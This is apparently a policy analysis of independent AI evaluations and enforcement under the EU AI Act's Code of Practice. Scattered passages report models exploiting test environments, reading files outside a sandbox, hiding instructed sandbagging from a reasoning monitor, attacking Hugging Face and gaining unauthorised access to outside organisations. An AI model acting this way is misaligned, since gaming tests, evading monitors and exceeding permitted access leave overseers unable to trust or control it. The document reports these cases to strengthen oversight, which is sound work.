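Evaluators have also written a standard for themselves, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), which includes a checklist for them to complete. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* dates the standard to 4 December 2025.

Under AEF-1, evaluators must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts in each evaluation. The system's provider must not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. This condition is weaker than the Code's, because an evaluator that gets 60% of its income from one company might be free of that company's control but would still depend on it financially. A completed AEF-1 checklist is useful evidence for the AI Office, but it doesn't prove independence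 under the Code.

The Forum's members have drawn criticism. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that most of them belong to a close network of people and funders with ties to the AI industry and to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much work on AI risk. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators over their ties to the movement.

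These ties could bias results in either direction. A funder who expects an AI catastrophe may welcome alarming findings, while one whose wealth is in AI company shares may not. The Code's definition covers neither case unless the funder is connected to the signatory. Using several evaluators with different sources of funding would help.

People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman then examined the standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) and found five main gaps.

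The most obvious gap in AEF-1's checklist is that its employment question covers only evaluation staff who *simultaneously* work for the provider or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can answer no. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosure section for this, so METR seems to have revealed the talks even though the question did not require it.

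A rule requiring evaluators to disclose ties to AI companies from the previous four years would easily close this gap. The journal *PNAS* uses the same period, counting competing interests from the previous 48 months. A four-year ban would exclude many of the best testers, since a lot of them have worked for AI companies. Two American heart associations let guideline panel members with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluator with a recent tie could similarly help build the tests and leave the conclusions to colleagues.

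AEF-1 also does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator, although evaluators must disclose a competitor's stake. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Goodfire, an interpretability company, as an outside assessor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and Anthropic may no longer hold the stake.

The Code has a similar gap, because its definition covers dependence on the signatory being tested but not on that signatory's rivals. A rival's influence would more likely make an evaluator too harsh than too lenient, which is less dangerous for the public. But the evaluator might also pass the signatory's secrets to the rival, and two companies that each had influence over the other's evaluator could both benefit from leniency. The Code's requirement for "suitable conflict of interest policies" could cover such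 cases if the AI Office read it that way.

The other three gaps are ties to family, friends and colleagues; donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies; and evaluators' hopes of future access. More disclosure would do much to close the first two gaps but little to close the third, since every evaluator would have to declare the same hope. Closing the third requires contracts that guarantee access in advance.

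### Who has tested recent models

A small number of organisations appear again and again in the public record of outside evaluations:

| Evaluator | Company | Work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Review of their most capable internal models, February to March 2026 |
| UK AISI | OpenAI | Tests of GPT-5.5's safeguards before release |
| METR | OpenAI | Time-horizon tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
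| METR | Anthropic | Several reviews of its risk reports, and employee-like access since October 2026 |
| SecureBio, Accenture | Anthropic | Named as evaluators in October 2026 |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026 |

None of this work automatically satisfies Appendix 3.5. METR's review of internal models, for instance, followed its own schedule, so it would count only if a provider used the results in the full risk assessment of a particular model. The time-horizon tests measured general ability on long tasks, which is relevant to several risks but is not enough to assess any of them.

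UK AISI is a government body and does not depend on fees from AI companies, so its financial independence is easy to show. But it also relies on the companies for access, and Anthropic reportedly did not give it access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Under the Code, Anthropic could use other qualified evaluators instead.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's criteria for evaluators, including expertise and independence. Under these criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This is close to the Code's definition. Because Accenture is a large consulting firm, the AI Office would also want to know how much other business the firm does with Anthropic.

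### Access for researchers after release

Measure 3.5 gives external evaluators a separate way to access a model once it is on the market. Its purpose is to help signatories monitor the released model, unlike Appendix 3.5, which is easy to confuse with it.

| | Appendix 3.5 | Measure 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| When | During a full risk assessment, including the one before release | After release |
| Selection | The provider appoints qualified evaluators | The provider publishes criteria for applicants |
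| Number | Not specified | "Adequate" |
| Access | Whatever the evaluations need | Free access to the most capable released version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any chains of thought |
| Provider's use of test data | No storing or analysis without permission | Only to assess and reduce systemic risk |
| Protection from retaliation | No specific clause | No legal or technical retaliation if evaluators follow the rules |
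| Exemptions | Similarly safe model, or a failed search | Similarly safe model |

Under Measure 3.5, evaluators must not, among other things, deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or endanger the public. They must also follow the provider's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. The provider may normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days after learning of them. It may delay longer if exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

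These protections are more explicit than those for evaluators who work before release, although a harsh finding at that stage can harm the provider more. Pre-release evaluators should therefore ask for similar terms in their contracts. Even Measure 3.5 rules out only legal and technical retaliation, such as a lawsuit or a blocked account. A provider could probably reject a critic's next application without breaching it.

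The two routes complement each other. Researchers with access for months can look for problems that nobody thought of during a four-week evaluation, but they arrive too late to influence the release. A provider that wrongly claims the "similarly safe or safer" exemption avoids both checks.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, leaders of several frontier companies called for evaluators to work inside their organisations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November describes an embedded evaluation as one in which qualified independent outsiders get access similar to an employee's to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Bak-Coleman compares these evaluators to the resident inspectors at nuclear power plants.

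Embedded evaluators could help with models that a company uses only internally, which may go a long time without a full assessment under Appendix 3. They could also read incident records and ask staff why a test was dropped, whereas an ordinary external evaluator sees only what the provider chooses to send.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, sets five conditions:

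1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Frontier companies do not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
2. Companies embed several organisations with different expertise and let them disclose where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may remove sensitive material only through a time-limited process.
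4. Companies do not retaliate, and evaluators have funding that will continue after an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for customers' and other third parties' data.

The letter is stricter on funding than the Code, which does not require that evaluators stay funded after an unfavourable report. Its signatories included the head of Transluce and staff of METR and SecureBio, all evaluators that stand to gain from such work. The AI Office therefore has reason to seek other views, although the letter's conditions seem sound.

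External evaluators may not achieve much with access alone. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that they also need enough resources, and that their findings must influence the company's decisions. Apollo proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which outsiders then try to verify or disprove. For example, outsiders can test the claim "our monitor catches at least 95% of attempts to disable logging", but not "our model is safe".

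Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for much verification of this kind. Companies do not yet make structured claims about loss of control, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish the underlying evidence for others to debate, because their verdicts would rest largely on private judgement. This objection is strongest for loss of control, since evaluators already have workable methods for testing narrower claims, such as how often a filter blocks a known type of attack.

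The AI Office plans to discuss embedded evaluations at an online workshop in January 2027. It has asked for proposals, which will also be the basis for selecting participants, and it will combine them into a document for comment before the meeting. Its questions include:

- which qualifications embedded evaluators need beyond those discussed in July, and how to count work they did under confidentiality agreements;
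- whether they should see internal-only models, training data, deployment logs and incident records;
- whether the work should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term, and how to settle disputes over its scope;
- what evaluators may publish, and when a provider may remove or delay material;
- whether independence requires rotating individual evaluators or a cooling-off period before they can work for the provider.

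The last question matters because embedding makes operational independence harder to maintain. Someone who spends a year in a company's offices may come to share its assumptions, make friends there or hope for a job. Rotation reduces this risk, but each newcomer needs time to learn the company's systems. Staggered terms might work best, with half the team changing every six months, so that some evaluators always know the systems.

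Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier labs. As public employees, the team members would not depend on the labs for money or future contracts, but the EU would have to recruit people with rare skills and give them a legal right to stay there.

An embedded evaluation could satisfy Appendix 3.5 if it also met the standards in the rest of Appendix 3. A team that only read internal reports and interviewed staff would probably not satisfy it, because the appendix requires external evaluators to conduct model evaluations themselves. The team could meet this requirement by choosing a few of the provider's most important tests and rerunning them with its own tasks.

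## What providers must report about their evaluations

An embedded evaluator can ask a provider's staff why they dropped a test, but the AI Office normally has to work from documents. The Code of Practice provides for three kinds:

| | Model Report (Measures 7.1 to 7.7) | Records kept for request (Measure 10.1) | Public summary (Measure 10.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | AI Office | AI Office, if it asks | Anyone |
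| Timing | By the time the model goes on the market | On request | No deadline |
| Content on evaluations | All relevant results, with methods and samples | Detailed description, including results and strategies | High-level description of the risk assessment's results |
| Permitted removals | Only what national security law requires | None specified | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |

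### What the Model Report must contain

Under Measure 7.2, the provider must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including its safety margins. Measure 7.3 covers the evidence. Among other things, Samwald and colleagues require:

- all evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks;
- a description of the tasks, how the provider ran and scored them, and how it elicited the model's abilities;
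- a comparison of the scores with human baselines (the scores people get on the same test) where applicable, and between model versions and test settings;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- a description of the access and other resources that internal and external evaluators had.

The word "all" matters because a provider could otherwise report only the result that suits it best. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and the provider runs the test five times. The lowest of the five scores will average about 44%, so reporting only that run would make the model look about 6 points weaker than it is.

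The provider still decides which results are relevant. It might leave out a test it abandoned halfway, or a high score from an early version of the model. The AI Office could ask for a list of every evaluation the provider started, with an explanation for each one left out of the report.

Measure 7.3 does not mention the number of tasks, the number of attempts or error bars. A provider probably has to include them anyway, because it must describe how it ran the evaluations and give any information relevant to understanding the results. But a provider could leave them out by describing its method vaguely, and the AI Office would then have to ask for them. Small and medium-sized providers may give less detail where their size and capacity make this necessary.

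### Reports from outside evaluators

Measure 7.4 requires the provider to include any available reports from its external evaluators and to explain why it chose those evaluators. If it had no external evaluators, it must show that one of the two exemptions applied. Including a report does not mean that the provider agrees with it.

Providers must share these reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. Since the provider usually negotiates the contract with the evaluator, it could agree to terms that keep a critical report from the AI Office. It could also ask for a spoken briefing, which would leave no report to include. A contract that requires a written report and expressly permits the evaluator to send it to the AI Office would prevent both problems.

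The evaluators can also tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they had, if the provider arranges this when it submits the Model Report. This is the better option, because evaluators who had only four days with the model have no reason to call that adequate.

### When the documents arrive

The AI Office may receive the Model Report as late as launch day, and the Code does not require the Office's approval before launch. The provider must finalise its Framework, which contains its risk tiers, at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, then give the AI Office access within five business days. The AI Office should therefore see the tiers before the scores, which makes it harder for a provider to move a threshold after a bad result. The provider must record any later change in a dated changelog entry, with an explanation.

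A provider may send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the provider is acting in good faith. In that case, the provider must send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for releasing the model and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The interim report doesn't have to contain the evaluation results, the random samples or the external reports, so the AI Office could have the provider's conclusion without most of the evidence for the first three weeks after launch.

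There is little reason to wait that long for the results, because the provider must complete its full risk assessment before launch. Writing the report may take another three weeks, but the provider could send the score tables on the first day.

The records kept under Measure 10.1 are a backup covering the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its safeguards and its evaluations. They don't explicitly include transcripts, but the AI Office may ask for additional random samples of transcripts after reading a Model Report, and a provider that has deleted them can't supply any. The safest course is to keep transcripts for at least as long as the model is on the market.

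### What five random samples can reveal

If a share p of the trajectories contains a fault, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen trajectories contains it is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share of trajectories with the fault | Chance of at least one in five samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | about 30,000 |

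Five samples are enough to find a fault that affects most of a test, such as software that cuts off the end of the instructions, but they are unreliable for finding rarer faults. If all five are clean, a fault could still affect up to 45% of the trajectories, at 95% confidence.

Some important behaviour is too rare to find by sampling. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes unwanted actions that occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Only automated monitoring of a very large number of runs is likely to find these. The Code partly allows for this by requiring providers to include any trajectory that materially informs the understanding of a risk, even if it is not in the random sample.

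Faults that several evaluations share are easier to find. A Model Report with 20 evaluations contains at least 100 samples. If a software bug affects 3% of the runs in every evaluation, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 100 samples contains it.

The AI Office may also ask for a "sufficiently large number" of random samples from an evaluation. The Code does not define this number, but the table suggests 29 samples for a first check and about 300 when a fault in 1% of runs could change the conclusion.

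The way the provider draws the samples also matters. If 10% of trajectories have a fault, a random set of five has no faulty trajectories 59% of the time, and a provider that draws three sets has a 93% chance of getting at least one such set to submit. To prevent this, the provider could send the AI Office a numbered list of all the trajectories, and the AI Office would then pick the numbers at random.

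The AI Office would often learn more by sampling successes and failures separately. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of runs and cheats in a fifth of those successes, so that 2% of all runs contain a successful cheat. The AI Office would need 149 samples from all the runs to have a 95% chance of finding one, but only 14 from the successes. It should sample the failures to look for poor elicitation.

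A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours to read an agent trajectory of 5 million tokens. Even five such samples are too much for one official to read, so the AI Office would need software to search them and would have to check how well that software works.

### Recognising a fault

An official who has the right transcript may still miss the fault. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains two examples. In one test, the model had to say which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one would. Some interim versions worked this out from a variable name in the test environment that included "single_true". In another test, Astra failed to exploit the software vulnerability it was assigned, but then recalled a different one and used it to run its own code.

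An official would notice the first fault only if they knew that the number of correct proteins was supposed to be secret, and the second only if they compared the vulnerability Astra used with the one in the task. Providers should therefore send each sample with a reference solution and a note of any information the model was not supposed to have.

Sandbagging can be even harder to spot. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous capabilities, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. Suppose 10% of the answers in a test were deliberate errors. Officials who recognised every such error would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of catching one. If they recognised them no more often than this monitor did, they would need at least 270. Astra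 was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can hide sandbagging but does not show that it sandbags in ordinary tests.

### A checklist for reporting

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a detailed reporting standard, and was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. This first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, though much of it would also suit other tests. Its 28 criteria cover details such as the number of questions, how the graders worked, the exact model version, the elicitation techniques, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the scores. It comes with a three-page template.

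STREAM would fill several of the gaps in Measure 7.3. Besides sample sizes and error bars, it asks developers to report who took part in the human baseline and how they were recruited. A score "above human level" means little if the humans were first-year students. STREAM also asks how long developers had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed about what the results meant. However, the Code requires five random samples, while STREAM asks for only one example question with a response.

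Like the AAIMES Network, McCaslin and colleagues would have developers share dangerous details privately with a trusted outside body. They add that the developer should publish a statement from that body, so the public knows someone outside the company has seen the withheld details.

McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM measures the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. A provider could get full marks for clearly describing a test with 12 questions and one attempt at each, but the description would at least let readers see that the test is weak.

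### What the public can see

Measure 10.2 requires much less than STREAM. Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they don't have to publish one for a "similarly safe or safer" model. A summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards, so a signatory could comply without giving any sample sizes.

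The public cannot see the full Model Reports, and the length or detail of a public summary or system card doesn't prove how complete the Model Report is. OpenAI, for example, describes the safeguards section of the Astra card as a summary of an internal report containing details it considers unsuitable for publication. Comparing the published documents is still useful because they show what companies are already able to report.

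*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses STREAM to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the companies published shortly before the Code. Two analysts independently assessed most of the evaluations, and the companies could comment on the results.

At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison fully or partly, but the best score for a single evaluation was only 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of the elicitation or specific conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed of their time, so the average report probably scored lower.

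Missing details can change what a result seems to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. It had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's developer, SecureBio, used a harder format in which the model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google's report left out the human baseline. Reed and colleagues added expert scores and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and possibly matched them on the other three.

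### Two companies' reports from 2026

OpenAI published the Astra card in September 2026. By then it was using SecureBio's harder format for the virology test, and it gave the number of questions and an expert baseline for each of its four main biology tests:

| Test | Questions | Threshold, based on expert scores | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
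| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Whether Astra scores above the threshold on the tacit knowledge test depends on how refusals are counted. The two ways of counting them give scores that differ by 16 of the 60 questions. SecureBio, which tested Astra separately, excluded refusals from its calculation and reported 57.8% on its virology test. A reader who saw only one of these scores could easily compare it with one calculated differently.

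The question counts also let readers estimate the uncertainty in a score. On the published protocols, Astra scored 45.4% even with refusals counted as successes, which is below the 54% threshold. But with one attempt per question, the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 55%, which includes the threshold. More attempts would narrow the interval, so a report should also give the number of attempts per question. OpenAI treated Astra as highly capable in biology anyway, so the uncertainty did not affect the decision.

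The general statement on elicitation is less useful. OpenAI wrote that it had used scaffolding and prompting "where relevant", the same phrase that the Future of Life Institute found in OpenAI's GPT-5 card. The descriptions of individual tests are better. In one test, Astra had to break into a web browser using OpenAI's standard Codex software, web access and up to 64 subagents. It took 29 hours to attack a version without some of the usual protections, and 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release.

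For its most demanding biology tests, OpenAI also ran a helpful-only version of the model. The scores were similar, for example 0.45 instead of 0.42 on a test about how coronaviruses enter cells, so refusals probably did not lower the model's scores much on these tests.

The card includes results from several outside testers. Irregular, working without public internet access, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI tested how well people could monitor Astra's reasoning, but it had limited time and could not complete its agentic tests. The AI Office needs to know about such limits so that it does not mistake a missing test for a good result.

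OpenAI also corrected the card on 22 September, 19 days after publication, changing Astra's scores on the medical benchmark HealthBench because the evaluation had been misconfigured. HealthBench does not test for any of the Code's four specified risks, but the same kind of mistake could occur in a test that does. The Code requires a changelog for updated Model Reports, so the AI Office should be able to see such corrections too.

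Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports five cyber evaluations, two of them new, and tests by UK AISI on a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). Anthropic concluded that the model was more capable at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 but less capable than Mythos 5. It also judged that Opus 5 posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5.

Relative claims like these are only as reliable as the tests of the other model. If Anthropic used such a comparison to claim an exemption under Appendix 2, it would have to explain in its Model Report how both models met the criteria. The AI Office would also want to know whether the two models had the same tools, token budgets and number of attempts.

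In the later card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic itself rated the incident as low severity, but an escape from a test environment is relevant to loss of control even if it did no damage. The AI Office would have good reason to ask for the whole trajectory.

### How companies' stated practices match the Code

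*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares public documents from more than a dozen companies with the Code's third draft. For most of the safety and security measures, it identifies relevant passages from at least five companies. This is a good answer to the objection that the Code includes measures that no company takes. But a relevant passage does not show that the company's practice would meet the standard, and the mapping does not assess legal compliance.

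Providers can use METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template. It is based mainly on the Code and written from the point of view of an imaginary developer. The August 2025 version has separate parts on qualified teams, adequate resources, suitable evaluations and the contents of Model Reports. METR released it into the public domain, so any company may copy it. A copied framework would show what a company promises to do, but the AI Office would still need the Model Report to check whether the company had done it.

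On 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, OpenAI published an account of how its practices match the Code. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) cites the company's testing before release, system cards, work with outside experts and safety frameworks. It covers policies and gives no details of any evaluation, so it is little help in judging the quality of OpenAI's evaluations.

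OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the framework the company uses for the Code, is more useful. It treats the Model Report and the published system cards as separate documents. Some of its wording is weaker than the Code's. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, whereas the Code requires external evaluators unless an exemption applies. OpenAI also considers a six-monthly update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. The Code's exemption applies only if the model's propensities and affordances have not changed either, so the Code could require an update for a model that had become more deceptive or gained new tools, even if OpenAI's wording would not.

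The largest difference concerns harmful manipulation. The Code requires measurable risk tiers and model evaluations for all four specified risks, and the provider must complete its assessment before release. OpenAI's public framework has tiers for the other three risks but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may deal with many manipulation risks better than testing beforehand. That may be true of influence operations, which are easier to see across many accounts than in a single conversation. The full framework and the Model Report may contain tiers and test results that OpenAI has not published, and the AI Office can check whether they do.

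## The AI Office's powers, expertise and first enforcement steps

The AI Office needs legal powers, and people who can use them, to see test results that a provider has not published. The powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December, the Office had sent formal requests for information, and the Commission was reportedly preparing its first formal investigations, into OpenAI and Anthropic.

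### From dialogue to fines

Supervision starts with technical compliance dialogues, in which the AI Office asks a provider how it assesses and reduces risks. The Office began these dialogues during the grace period and planned to intensify them afterwards. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Office sees them as "a first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers if they are not enough.

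A dialogue suits many questions about evaluation quality. An official can ask why the provider allowed the model 10 attempts at a task instead of 50, and follow up at once if the answer is poor. But the fines for incomplete or misleading answers apply to formal requests, so a provider risks less by being vague in a dialogue.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three formal powers that escalate in sequence, with fines to back them up:

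| Step | What the Commission can do | Possible use for evaluation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and information | Get logs, test plans and the result of every attempt |
| Article 92 | Evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so | Rerun tests with new tasks, another scorer or stronger elicitation |
| Article 93 | Request compliance, safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Have the provider repeat a weak evaluation |
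| Article 101 | Impose fines | Penalise a serious failure to evaluate properly |

The Commission can use a request under Article 91 to fill gaps in the Model Report, for example by obtaining complete logs if it needs them to assess compliance. If a provider does not answer, the Commission can send a new request, after which the provider risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

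Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance, but only if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Scientific Panel. In both cases the AI Office must consult the AI Board first.

The first condition should be easy to meet when the Office doubts the quality of a test, because documents alone often can't reveal faults such as contamination. The sequence still takes time, because the Office has to request information, wait for the reply and work out what remains unanswered.

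Under Article 93, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting any measures. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and take no further action. For example, a provider that gave its external evaluators only a week might commit to giving them 20 business days and permission to fine-tune its next three models. It is unclear whether a commitment to better testing would count as addressing a systemic risk, but the AI Office has a good argument that it should, because providers need adequate tests to choose adequate safeguards.

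Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Article 101 sets the same maximum for withholding information or access as for other infringements, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding them.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. The Commission adopted it on 20 July, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Before a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in at most 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts that period,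 up to a total of ten years (not counting time in court). This limit fits well with the Code's rule that signatories keep descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after release.

Under the regulation, the Commission can also order interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of an infringement. This power partly makes up for the lack of an approval step before launch. But the Commission would need evidence beforehand, and the Model Report may not arrive until launch day or later. Evidence for an emergency order based on a bad evaluation would therefore probably have to come from a whistleblower, an outside tester or an earlier dialogue.

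### What the Commission can ask for in its own evaluation

A decision to request access must specify the technical means, the parts of the model and the time limit. The Commission can request access to the source code, the model's weights and the servers that host it, as well as the ability to inspect and change its internal state. This access may match that of the provider's employees. The deepest access the Commission can request is at least equal to the highest level in the scheme by Charnock and colleagues. The access must be appropriate to its purpose, so the Commission probably could not demand the weights only to repeat a multiple-choice test.

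Two details in the European Commission's regulation address practical problems that outside testers have met. The Commission's decision can set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, which matters most for long agent runs. The Commission can also have the provider switch off logging of the Commission's sessions, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. That would keep new test questions from reaching the provider, which could otherwise train its next model on them. But the provider's security staff couldn't then watch for misuse of a model that may have few safeguards, so the Commission would need good security of its own.

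The Commission can appoint independent experts from a standing list, directly from the Scientific Panel or through public procurement. When it assesses their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as any contracts the experts had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This test is broader than the Code's definition of independence, although 12 months is fairly short. A contract does not automatically exclude an expert. The provider may object to an appointment but cannot veto it.

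The Commission might struggle to apply this test to the best evaluators. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired METR, among other specialists, to help it recognise signs that models are evading human oversight. METR also relies on providers for access to their unreleased models. Any access agreements might count as contracts with providers, and the Commission would have to decide how much they matter. If it ruled out everyone with such ties, it would lose many of the people who know how to test these models.

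### Staff, contractors and advisers

Before enforcement began, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave these figures in a parliamentary reply quoted by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity expertise is useful for assessing cyber offence, one of the four specified risks, and for examining test environments, but less useful for judging a biology test or a study of manipulation.

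The Office has been growing. McNeil (2026) reported on 31 July, in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, that it was adding 38 people. Forkast, a trade news site, says the Office is recruiting 40 contract staff, which would bring the total to about 165. That total may be slightly too low, because it matches the European Commission's older figure of more than 125 staff plus the 40 recruits. Starting from 140 would give about 180. The new posts are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technology specialists, so only some of the recruits will be able to examine an evaluation.

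Outside observers have called for many more staff. Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An MEP writing in European Business Review wanted over 200 people in the two units that handle the Act. The safety unit has about 40, a quarter of Pour Demain's figure, although staff in other units also work on these models.

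The Office has had trouble filling its technical posts. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the safety unit had no head from the Office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, few European nationals have the necessary skills, and those who do often leave for higher pay in the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

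The post of lead scientific adviser was also still vacant in December 2025. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, now holds it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The job includes supporting model testing and evaluation, as well as innovation and AI adoption.

Contractors can supply some of the missing skills. Besides the work by METR, the European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including one lot on evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. This focus makes sense because agent tests are among the hardest to run and interpret correctly. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission department that houses the AI Office, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

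The Scientific Panel adds 60 independent experts. The Commission appointed them in June 2026 for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise on matters including evaluation methods and can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. An alert needs a simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

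Most of the panel's members work in academia, and the European Commission lists capability evaluation, risk assessment methods and cyber offence among their specialities. Panel members Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald chaired working groups on the Code. They know what the drafters meant by terms such as external validity, though they may be inclined to defend their own text. The panel can help settle difficult scientific questions, but its members have other jobs and can't replace a permanent team that reads every Model Report.

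### August to December 2026

The first formal requests, dated 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, notes that providers of systemic-risk models also got questions about Article 55. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia.

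Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with the copyright rules, and had asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. It did not send safety questions to every such developer because it was already in close dialogue with some of them. A developer that received no safety questions may therefore have answered the same questions informally.

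In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

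The Scientific Panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October about losses of control, and then contributed questions to the requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to account for every case in which a model breached containment. At its regular meeting on 23 November, the panel discussed the scope of its first work on evaluations and on four areas of risk.

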